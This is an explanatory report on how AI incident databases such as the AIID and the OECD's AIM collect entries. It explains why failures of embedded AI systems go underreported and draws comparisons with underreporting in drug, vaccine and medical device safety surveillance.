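# Which AI failures incident databases miss, and how to estimate the true amount of harm

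## How AI incident databases work and where failures drop out

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system contributed to harm. Engineers use these databases to avoid repeating old mistakes, and researchers and policymakers use them to judge which harms are common or growing. McGregor (2020) introduced one of the best-known in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modeling it on aviation's accident records and the numbered list of software vulnerabilities that security engineers share. The aviation comparison holds only in part, because aviation has investigators, while AI incident databases span many industries and, as Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights*, have none. They depend on what someone has already published, mainly in the trade and news press.

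Some kinds of failure are more likely than others to go unrecorded, as two examples adapted from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) show. In the first, an American company's chatbot produces a shocking answer. The user posts a screenshot, the post spreads, and the company issues a public statement. In the second, a lender in a non-English-speaking country uses a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to everyone who lives in certain postcodes. Some of them lose loans they should have had. None has the money to bring a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. A database would almost certainly record only the chatbot's answer, although the credit-scoring model may have hurt far more people.

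The chatbot is a conversational system, meaning that people know they are talking to an AI. The credit model is an embedded system, meaning an AI component inside another product or process, which the people affected may not know about. Some embedded systems are also visible systems, meaning that people easily notice their failures and blame them on AI. Driver assistance is one example, because a crash involving it leaves a damaged car and sometimes leads to a regulator's inquiry.

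### How three databases find their entries

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which McGregor introduced, and human editors review it. The source is usually a news article, and occasionally a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors check that the source describes a specific event, that the harm or near harm was real, that an AI system helped to cause it, and that the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, they apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

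The bar for harm is fairly low. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, and so can a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops at the last moment. Routine downtime doesn't count as harm. Hazards that have not yet led to an event go into a separate category, "issues".

The AI Incident Database groups articles about the same event under one incident number. In late September 2026, the highest number on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was 1697, which slightly overstates the total because editors retire duplicates. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new numbers from May through July. A new number can refer to an old event. One incident added in September, based on a news story from October 2022, concerned a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife.

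The AIID's contents have depended heavily on what a small number of people read, mostly in English. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors send in what they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or search foreign-language sources with translation software. Contributions were more concentrated in May 2024, when four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). One of the four, Daniel Atherton, who also co-wrote the editing guide, accounted for 23%. The Guardian, The Verge and the New York Times supplied the most reports.

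The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses an automated search to build its database, AIM. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial news platform, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes only the events that the platform has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, which leaves about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look unrelated to harm. A larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events, first from a summary of the event and then article by article. Each event gets the most common label among its articles.

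The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that causes actual harm, directly or indirectly, to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists both together, so it is easy to overlook that a quoted total includes hazards. The monitor had about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026, up from roughly 18,935 around 10 November, an increase of some 29 a day. When Mengesha and colleagues counted the entries in the spring, 5,312 of 14,530 were hazards. Five of the eight entries dated 5 December were hazards, including a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and a warning from the investor Jaan Tallinn about human extinction.

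AIM also sometimes records the same event more than once. It adds articles to an event for four days after the event first appears, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably become a separate event. Such articles may cover a lawsuit or an inquiry months later, or look back at several cases. AIM compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file and uses a language model to decide whether to merge them, but some duplicates remain. For example, two entries dated 4 December 2026 describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 full matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories.

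AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers algorithms and automation in general, and includes controversies as well as incidents. For example, it has an entry on the dispute over Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue page. Anyone can submit a case through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, where AIAAIC expresses particular interest in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system fed a backlash. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 entries on 5 May 2024, and an undated description from AIAAIC gives more than 1,000. They also quote its definition of an incident, which requires that the event "becomes public", so a credit-scoring failure that nobody wrote about would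 not count.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a failure must pass through to enter a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Nearly every filter affects the two failures described at the beginning differently.

Detection means that a harm occurs and someone could notice it. A chatbot's user reads the bad answer, but a loan applicant sees only a refusal, and a wrongful refusal looks the same as a justified one. The error becomes apparent only when someone compares many decisions.

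Next, someone has to attribute the harm to an AI failure. This is easy when the AI is a chatbot, but an applicant rejected by a bank is more likely to blame the bank, a clerk or her own finances. Attribution can remain unclear even after a national scandal. Dutch authorities falsely accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some of those families lost their children to foster care. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that it is still unclear when the faulty algorithmic components entered the decision process.

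The failure must then leave a record that survives. A screenshot is enough for the chatbot. A lender might keep its decisions but not the scores behind them, and replacing the model may destroy the remaining evidence.

Disclosure means that the record reaches someone who reports it. This is much easier for the chatbot's user, who holds the evidence herself and has no reason to keep quiet, than in the credit score case, where the lender holds the evidence and has good reason to keep quiet. Agarwal and Nene note that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC can compel or reward a report.

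Incident databases can still miss a published report. AIM will miss an article about "the benefits office's computer" if Event Registry doesn't tag it with an AI concept, and the AIID will miss it if no contributor comes across it. Atherton and McGregor expect their own database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harms that occur inside private organisations or "as ordinary administration".

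The last filter is scope, and one of the AIID's rules particularly affects embedded systems. Editors file an aggregate study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying individual cases. This includes an audit showing that a score wrongly rejects one applicant in twenty, and for many embedded systems such an audit is the best evidence anyone will ever have. However, Paeth and colleagues write that the AIID does index some society-wide harms that nobody could observe in an individual, though they call these perhaps the hardest entries to analyse.

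An embedded failure can pass all six. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI scribe, software that writes up medical appointments, had put a false claim of illegal drug use into a patient's record. The AI Incident Database listed the case about a month later. The patient had agreed to AI transcription, so she knew what to blame. The error was in writing, and she was willing to talk to a journalist. If nobody had mentioned the software to her, she might have thought the doctor had made the mistake and only complained to the clinic.

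### How the filters multiply

Each filter acts only on the failures that the earlier ones let through. Let *p*₁ be the probability that someone detects a failure, *p*₂ the probability that someone attributes it to AI given that someone has detected it, and so on up to *p*₆. The probability that the failure ends up in the database is then

P(recorded) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

This is the chain rule of probability, which doesn't require the filters to be independent as long as each probability is conditional on passing the earlier filters. For example, a disclosure probability of 0.1 must mean that one in ten of the failures already noticed, blamed on AI and documented reaches a person who reports it.

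The figures in this table are invented. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of anything.

| Filter | Chatbot failure | Embedded failure | Chatbot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 times |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 times |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 times |
| Capture | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | none |
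| All six | 0.29 | 0.0015 | about 190 times |

Each filter passes chatbot failures at most five times as often as embedded-system failures, but together the filters make a chatbot failure about 190 times as likely to enter the database. Suppose 1,000 chatbot failures and 2,000 embedded-system failures occur in a year. The database would gain about 290 chatbot entries and three embedded-system entries. A reader would conclude that chatbots account for nearly all failures, even though embedded systems had twice as many in this example.

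The order of the filters also limits what any one remedy can do. If a new law raised the disclosure rate for embedded failures from 0.1 to 0.5, their overall chance of reaching a database would rise to only 0.0075. Even with perfect disclosure and capture, that chance could not exceed 0.03, because 97% of these failures drop out before anyone has a record to disclose.

A single probability for "embedded failures" averages over very different cases, since a death is far more likely to pass the filters than a small overcharge by the same system. A lawsuit or newspaper investigation can get a failure through several filters at once, so Mengesha and colleagues give bias cases that reach the courts a moderate chance of inclusion. The total also depends on how an incident is defined. The Dutch benefits scandal could be counted as one incident or as one for each family, and Paeth and colleagues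 describe a tension between the two that no editing rule settles.

### What a raw count mixes together

Epidemiologists call it passive surveillance when they wait for people to send in reports, and active surveillance when they search a defined set of people, sites, records or decisions for harm, whether or not anyone has reported it. By this standard all three databases are passive, even AIM, which searches intensively but only in the news. A better search of published articles would improve capture but leave the other five filters unchanged. Active surveillance of the credit score would mean drawing a sample of loan decisions and checking them.

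The reporting fraction is the share of events of a given kind that reach a database, and the underreporting rate is one minus that fraction. In the invented example, the reporting fractions are 0.29 and 0.0015. Because these fractions differ, the failures recorded differ systematically from the failures that occur. This difference is called coverage bias.

Two more terms describe what happens in the world, whatever the database holds. Exposure is the number of uses, decisions or people in which a harm could have occurred. Incidence is the number of new harms in a stated period, either as a total or per unit of exposure. If each recorded harm gets one entry, then

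entries = exposure × harms per use × reporting fraction.

A rise in entries can come from any of the three terms, which can move in opposite directions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in the first year people use a system 10 million times, it causes one harm per 100,000 uses, and 5% of harms reach the database. That gives 100 harms and five entries. In the second year, use grows to 30 million, the system improves to one harm per 200,000 uses, and 10% of harms reach the database because journalists have become interested. That gives 150 harms and 15 entries. Entries have tripled, but total harm has grown by only half and the risk per use has halved, so a headline about the threefold rise would mislead readers about both. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that self-harm linked to chatbots also rose in total but fell per use between 2024 and 2025.

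An incident rate is useful only if its denominator is appropriate. The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to attract more media attention. This share corrects for the growing volume of AI coverage, but it could fall while harm per use rose, because the number of AI articles doesn't measure how much AI is used. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) more carefully limits its findings to media attention, both in its title and in its method, which tracks how the proportion of coverage shifts among 14 themes. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting the AIID's counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of coverage bias.

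Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded harm as a lower bound on true harm. They argue that this is reasonable for most kinds of harm, even where a database counts some incidents twice, because underreporting is so widespread. The argument is sound for a category where many cases are missing and the entries are carefully edited. It is weaker for a narrow search of AIM, where 77 matches can turn out to be three cases, and weaker still where the entries rest on allegations that later prove false.

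A database search can return nothing even when hundreds of failures have occurred. If the reporting fraction is 0.0015 and each failure reaches the database independently of the others, 600 embedded failures would have about a 40% chance of leaving no entry.

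## What drug and device reporting shows about missing reports

Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects and faulty devices to health regulators, much as contributors submit news stories to the AI Incident Database. Both kinds of reporting are passive, but drug and device reporting is older, and researchers have often searched for the cases it missed.

### Measuring the gap

To measure underreporting, researchers search intensively for every case in a defined group of patients, then check how many of those cases reached the reporting system. If the search finds 200 drug reactions and the regulator received reports of 12, the reporting fraction is 6% and the underreporting rate is 94%.

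The 200 and the 12 are invented, but the 94% matches a published estimate. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) found a median under-reporting rate of 94% across 37 studies from 12 countries. The middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%, which means that between 18% and 2% of reactions were reported. Across that range, the factor needed to correct a count runs from roughly 6 to 50.

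Evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious reactions more often than trivial ones. In five of the general-practice studies, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, however, the median for more serious reactions was 95%. In another 19 studies, which each examined specific pairings of a drug with a serious reaction, the median was 85%.

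These rates can be too high or too low. Even an intensive search misses some reactions, which makes the reporting system look more complete than it is. The search can also count illnesses that the drug didn't cause, which doctors may have been right not to report.

Most studies of underreporting are also probably out of date, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026), because reporting rules have changed and reports have multiplied. The paper still cites a 2006 estimate that 5–10% of reactions get reported.

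### Where device reports disappeared

An underreporting rate doesn't show where the reports got lost. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, traced this for problems with hospital equipment in *Medical Devices* (1986). It asked a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about the most significant problems staff had had with ten kinds of device during 1984. The hospitals described 1,176 problems, of which 9% involved an injury and 37% had the potential to cause serious injury or death.

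GAO found that hospitals had reported about 51% of the problems, or about 600, to someone outside the hospital. They had reported fewer than half of the problems that involved a patient injury. Most reports went to the device's manufacturer or distributor, and 83% were oral, so there was usually no formal document to pass on. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, never heard about 99% of the problems. It heard about roughly a dozen, or about one in fifty of those reported outside the hospital.

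The half of device problems that were reported outside the hospital was a biased sample. Hospitals were more likely to report a problem if the device was under warranty or a service contract, and more likely to report a design flaw than a user's mistake. A similar preference would distort the record of AI failures, since many involve someone relying on a score or summary they should have questioned.

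Hospitals took some step to prevent a recurrence in 85% of the cases they kept to themselves, most often repairing or replacing a part. This may have fixed the device, but it gave the FDA no chance to warn other hospitals that owned the same model. Of the health professionals surveyed, 53% didn't know that the FDA had a reporting system, despite several attempts to publicise it.

The survey describes reporting before December 1984, when a new rule began requiring manufacturers to tell the FDA about problems that had caused, or might cause, injury or death. The health department, which oversees the FDA, suggested that the rule would solve much of what the auditors had found. GAO expected only a slight improvement, because manufacturers can pass on only what they hear. If hospitals kept telling outsiders about only 51% of problems, the FDA would not learn of the other 49% even if every manufacturer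 complied fully. GAO proposed recruiting a representative sample of hospitals to report instead, and the FDA later built a network of recruited hospitals called MedSun.

Even the 99% figure covers only problems that hospital staff had noticed and connected with a device. If a monitor gave slightly wrong readings all year and nobody realised, it would not be among the 1,176. Unnoticed failures like this may be the most common kind for AI embedded in hospital software.

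### How the reporting fraction varies

Vaccines allow a finer comparison, because health authorities know roughly how many doses people have received. Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*, divided the rate at which people reported an event by the rate at which it occurred in controlled studies:

reporting fraction = (reports ÷ doses) ÷ (cases found by a study ÷ doses in that study).

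One of the two systems was VAERS, the US national system, which takes reports from doctors, manufacturers and the public. It captured 68% of cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine, but less than 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise for two serious conditions, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and Guillain-Barré syndrome (in which the immune system attacks the nerves). They took the true rates from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccination records to medical records in several large American health organisations.

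In their figures for the 2009 swine flu vaccine, the Datalink had nine cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 1,480,135 doses, or 6.08 per million. VAERS had 86 confirmed reports after 64.6 million doses, or 1.33 per million. Dividing 1.33 by 6.08 gives a reporting fraction of 22%. Among men aged 17–44, the same calculation gives 15% for civilians and 55% for members of the armed forces. Miller and colleagues suggest that the armed forces' reporting policy might explain their higher figure.

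The table combines these results with the earlier ones that Miller and colleagues cite.

| Event | Share that reached VAERS |
|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis after the 2009 swine flu vaccine | 76% |
| Paralytic polio after the oral polio vaccine | 68% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after an HPV vaccine | 64% |
| Intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after a rotavirus vaccine | 47% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2009 swine flu vaccine | 15–55% |
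| Anaphylaxis after six other vaccines | 13–27% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2012–13 seasonal flu vaccine | 12% |
| Rash after the MMR vaccine | under 1% |

Some of these percentages are much less certain than they look. The 64% for the HPV vaccine depends on a single case that the Datalink found in 2.8 million doses. By a standard calculation, one observed case is compatible with a true average of 0.03 to 5.6 cases, so the reporting fraction could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. The 55% for the armed forces comes from five reports, and its comparison rate covers patients of all ages and both sexes. The gap between the percentages for polio and rashes is too wide for this sort of error to explain.

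VAERS captured about 25% of anaphylaxis cases after MMR vaccination but under 1% of rashes, although the two estimates come from different decades. So even for one vaccine in one reporting system, raw counts would greatly overstate how common anaphylaxis is relative to rashes.

Severity explains part of this, and how easily a doctor can link an illness to its cause probably explains some of the rest. The United States had eliminated naturally circulating polio, so a doctor who saw a new case of paralysis from polio had an obvious reason to suspect the vaccine. Guillain-Barré syndrome can follow an infection or have no apparent cause, and a doctor may never ask about a flu shot five weeks earlier. *Surveillance for Safety After Immunization*, a review of VAERS reports from 1991 to 2001 by Zhou, Pool and colleagues, notes that people are more likely to report events that are serious or that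 begin soon after the injection. Damage from a bad credit score, by contrast, may take months to appear.

Reports can also be wrong, and for some events wrong reports matter more than missing ones. People are asked to report to VAERS even when they are unsure that the vaccine was responsible. When the FDA and the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, reviewed 206 deaths reported in 1990–1991, they attributed only one to a vaccine. Zhou and colleagues add that most reported deaths turned out to be sudden infant deaths, and that the infants' ages and the seasons in which they died matched the usual pattern for that syndrome. Multiplying the 206 to allow for underreporting would have further overstated the deaths caused by vaccines. The AI Incident Database has a stricter test for causation, but it also accepts alleged harms.

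### Reports that rise when harm does not

Reporting fractions also change over time. For example, the FDA licensed a rotavirus vaccine in August 1998, and by 7 July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. In mid-July the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the finding and advised doctors to postpone the vaccine, and the manufacturer stopped distributing it. By the end of December VAERS had 121 reports, all for children vaccinated before 17 July. Reports rose eightfold largely because doctors and parents now knew what to look for.

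Fifteen reports were enough to raise the alarm because VAERS had previously received only three reports of intussusception after any other vaccine. A passive system can therefore reveal a new danger even if it counts the cases poorly. A few similar entries in an AI incident database may also justify an investigation long before they can support an estimate of the total harm.

The number of reports can also double while the risk stays the same. VAERS received 40 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccination in the 1992–93 season and 80 in the next. The increase prompted a study, which found that the vaccine's risk had not changed. Over both seasons, the risk was slightly more than one extra case per million people vaccinated.

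Publicity doesn't always increase reporting, though. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, looked at FDA safety alerts on 100 drugs. For 43 of them, they could compare the real alert with a sham one, an arbitrary date five quarters earlier. Reports rose by at least half in the two quarters after seven of the real alerts and seven of the sham ones. The results were no more pronounced for the specific reactions the alerts named. Over four quarters, the median change was a fall of 5% after real alerts and a rise of 59% after sham ones.

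This is good evidence that not every warning sets off a wave of reports, but it doesn't show that warnings leave the reporting fraction unchanged. Hoffman and colleagues counted reports without adjusting for how many people took each drug. If an alert made doctors prescribe less of a drug and report more of its side effects, the two changes could cancel out. The sham dates also fell earlier in each drug's life, when its use may still have been growing. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, which had built a platform for analysing these reports, so they had an interest in showing that the data were sound. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that several studies of single drugs or drug classes found a surge, including one in reports of muscle damage from statins after an alert about one statin.

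Researchers disagree in much the same way about the "Weber effect", the idea that reports on a new drug peak at the end of its second year and then fall. J.C.P. Weber described the pattern in 1984 for a group of anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain. British guidelines at the time asked doctors to pay special attention to a drug's side effects in its first two years. Weber wrote that the decline was in reports of mild reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant, a detail later accounts often omit.

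*The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically climbed for three quarters and then stayed level for the next thirteen. Only six of the 42 drugs with enough data showed a statistically significant decline after the second year. This paper, by largely the same team, also lacks figures on use. If the number of patients kept growing while reports stayed level, the share of patients who had a reaction reported must have fallen. The paper does cite another study that adjusted for use and also found no Weber effect.

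Other products have behaved differently. VAERS received the most reports about the chickenpox vaccine soon after the vaccine's approval in 1995, and the number then fell every year even as distribution grew. About 95% of those reports described nonserious events, which fits Weber's original description. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a 2025 analysis of three new spinal muscular atrophy drugs in the European Union, found the effect in only one. For AI products, a fall in entries doesn't prove that a product has improved, but it would be a mistake to correct automatically for fading novelty.

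A change in reporting rules can affect the number of reports more than publicity or novelty does. Germany had 5.6 reports of drug reactions per 10,000 patients with prescriptions in 2017 and 12.3 in 2018, according to Dubrall and colleagues. They attribute the increase mainly to a European requirement that took full effect in November 2017, under which drug companies must forward nonserious reports to the European database as well as serious ones. Reports of nonserious reactions rose about tenfold between 2017 and 2020, mostly because consumers sent more of them, while the rate for serious reactions barely changed. Dubrall and colleagues could distinguish between possible explanations because they had the number of patients for each year and had separated the reports by seriousness and sender, whereas yearly totals alone would have looked like a sudden rise in drug reactions.

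### Why people don't report

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why doctors, nurses and pharmacists fail to report. It sorted the reasons using a list that Inman, an early researcher on the subject, called the "seven deadly sins" and others have since extended. "Ignorance" appeared in 86% of the studies. It covers not recognising a reaction, not knowing how to report it, and believing that only serious reactions need reporting. "Lethargy", which includes lack of time and putting off the report, appeared in 85%.

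Those percentages are shares of studies, not of professionals. In the studies that mentioned each reason, on average about 38% of respondents cited ignorance and 33% cited lethargy. Other common reasons were fear of looking foolish for reporting a suspicion and doubt that anyone could establish whether the drug had caused the harm. Fear of legal trouble came up in 29% of the studies. Age, sex and job made little difference.

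Patients give similar reasons for not reporting, though far fewer studies have asked them. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found 13 studies, ten of which mentioned ignorance, including not knowing that patients could report. Some patients thought that reporting was the doctor's job, and others saw no point once the reaction had passed. In three studies, better-educated people were more likely to report. If the same holds for AI, incident databases will receive the fewest reports from people with little education, who may also be the most exposed to automated decisions about benefits and debt.

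People can support reporting and still not report. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 surveys of health workers about medical devices, all but one from India. Although 94% agreed that reporting improves patient safety, only 17% had ever reported an event. Part of the gap is because only 45% had come across an event, but most of those who had apparently didn't report it.

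People who don't bother to report a side effect probably don't bother to fill in a questionnaire about it either, so lethargy may be more common than all of these surveys suggest. García-Abeijon and colleagues found that none of their 65 studies described the people who hadn't responded.

Training increases reporting, but the improvement fades. Doctors also have advantages that a clerk in a benefits office lacks. They learn about side effects as students, and they have an official form and a regulator to send it to. A clerk who suspects that a fraud score is wrong may have nobody to tell except a manager, and is unlikely to have heard of an AI incident database.

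### What legal duties leave undone

American manufacturers have had to report device problems for about four decades. Their reports make up more than 95% of the FDA database MAUDE, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report after learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

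*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) checked how often manufacturers met that deadline. For 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, it compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the report arrived. Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than six months. The late reports included 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries.

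The remaining 685,094 reports, almost one in six, had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, states that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that total includes these reports, some of which may have been on time. Only about 600,000 were demonstrably late.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk ones. A researcher using MAUDE to compare two insulin pumps could easily conclude that one was safer when its manufacturer was just slower to file reports.

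The study measures only the last stage of reporting, which starts when the manufacturer learns of an event, so it leaves out problems that hospitals never mention. It also leaves out events that manufacturers know about but never report, because it could include only reports that eventually arrived. Even with 71% of those reports on time, the fraction of all events that get reported could still be very low. The study also relies on manufacturers to give the correct date they learned of each event.

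Even when a report reached the FDA on time, the public might not have seen it. For about two decades, the agency let some manufacturers file certain well-understood problems in periodic summaries, which it kept out of its public database, MAUDE. It ended the programme in 2019, after Kaiser Health News reported on it, and released the old data. Until then, a surgeon who searched MAUDE for a device could have found few reports of a fault that the manufacturer had disclosed to the FDA many times. A law that requires AI companies to report to a regulator could leave the same gap in public incident databases.

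### How far the comparison with AI holds

The 94% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI, because the drug studies measure how often people use an official channel to report a recognised kind of event, whereas most AI incident databases depend on journalists. The true figure for AI could be much higher or lower, depending on the kind of failure.

Drugs also have features that make it possible to measure missing reports, the most basic of which is a name. The rotavirus alarm was raised because 15 reporters in different places all named the same vaccine. If 15 banks bought the same credit-scoring model and each wrongly rejected a customer, the customers would complain about 15 different banks, if they complained at all, and nobody reading the complaints would see the common cause.

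A drug usually also has a prescriber, who knows what the patient took, has some idea of what might go wrong, and may see the patient again. The evidence shows that prescribers often don't report reactions, but they can at least recognise them. Many embedded AI systems have nobody in that position, and a loan officer who rejects an application, for example, may see only a number on a screen.

Finally, prescriptions and vaccinations leave a record of who received what, so researchers can find everyone exposed and look for harm among them. Miller and colleagues got their true rates this way. People rarely have any record of the algorithms that have assessed them, so even a dedicated investigator would struggle to list the people to check.

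These differences matter less for chatbots and visible systems such as driver assistance, where people generally know which product they used. The comparison with drugs therefore works best for the AI failures that incident databases already cover best.

Medical software falls somewhere in between, because an established reporting system already covers it. MAUDE received 5.1 million reports between 2015 and 2019, and *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counts only 215 of them about software-only products. That count excludes software built into other equipment, and we can't tell whether 215 is too few without knowing how widely hospitals used these products.

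AI could arguably be easier to track than drugs. Health authorities often don't know how many doses of a vaccine people have received, so many VAERS rates use the number of doses distributed, which researchers generally have to request from manufacturers. Software can automatically record every use, along with the time, input, output and version. A lender that kept such logs would know exactly how many times it had used the software. It could also find everyone a faulty version had scored, including people who never suspected an error.

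By the early 2000s, the Vaccine Safety Datalink covered more than seven million people in eight health organisations. Because it draws on routine medical data, it records illnesses whether or not anyone blames a vaccine, and it includes all the vaccinated people who stayed well. A benefits office could similarly link each fraud score to the investigation that followed, the result of any appeal, and any money the office later paid back.

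But the Datalink needs records of both exposure and outcomes, and an AI log covers only exposure. Health organisations already hold both, because the clinic that gives a vaccine often treats the patient who later falls ill. When a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects a tenant, the software company has the score, but the record of what happened to the tenant is elsewhere, perhaps at a homeless shelter. Outsiders would need access to both sets of records and a way to match them. The company might also have deleted its logs, or never kept them.

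A later search of medical notes may find a vaccine reaction that nobody reported, but some outcomes don't exist in any record. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so even a complete log of its decisions can't show which refusals were mistakes.

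## AI medical devices: few reports under a mandatory scheme

AI medical devices are the closest thing to a direct test of how mandatory reporting works for embedded AI. Many are parts of a larger product, such as software that cleans up a scanner's images, and patients may not know that AI is involved. Unlike the lender with the faulty credit score, the manufacturers of these devices have a legal duty to report failures. The FDA had authorised 950 of the devices by August 2024. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by the British consultancy Hardian Health, gives a later count of just over 1,500.

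### What manufacturers must report

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on AI devices in the FDA's MAUDE database. Manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that their device caused or contributed to, or may have. They must also report a malfunction, meaning a failure to perform as intended, if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it hurt nobody the first time.

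The cause can be user error or poor labelling as well as a fault in the device. If a manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, it must report within five days instead of the usual 30. Hospitals and importers must also report, while individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

MAUDE doesn't mark which devices use AI, so researchers search it for each device on the FDA's list of AI devices.

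### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports. Of these, 857 (91%) were of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths. For devices without AI, 77% of reports were of malfunctions.

A few products account for most of the reports. A system that identifies microbes in patients' samples had 319, mostly for naming the wrong organism, and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app had 275. Babic and colleagues' table sorts the 943 reports into 20 product categories. The four largest hold 776, or 82%, so no four devices can account for more than that. Yet Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. It is therefore uncertain whether the reports are more concentrated than those on other devices.

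A long list of reports may mean that a manufacturer is careful. According to Hardian Health, the maker of one radiotherapy planning program reported small problems more than 90 times and resolved them. HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from scans, regularly reviews its own results and reports possible missed diagnoses. A hospital that chose between products by counting reports would penalise both companies for reporting problems. It might also favour a system for sending patients' alarms to clinicians because the system had only two reports in Babic and colleagues' data, even though both described an emergency alert that never reached the right person.

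All 943 reports lack the location of the event, as do 90% of device reports in general. This omission may matter more for AI, because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another with different patients. The AI reports are also more likely to lack the date of the event (32%, against 22% for devices in general) and the reporter's occupation (30%, against 13%).

The event types can also mislead. Both deaths were of people who used the glucose meter, but neither report attributes the death to it. One injury report concerned a patient whose HeartFlow analysis came back negative in January 2019 and who later needed urgent treatment for a heart problem. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software. Some of the glucose meter's "malfunctions" were user errors, such as a customer using expired test strips.

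A report about an AI device may have nothing to do with AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) classified 108 of 429 such reports (25%) as potentially related to AI. Another 148 (35%) had too little information to tell, and the remaining 173 (40%) apparently had another cause. AI's true share could be as high as 60%, but it could also be below 25%, because some of the potential links may not be real.

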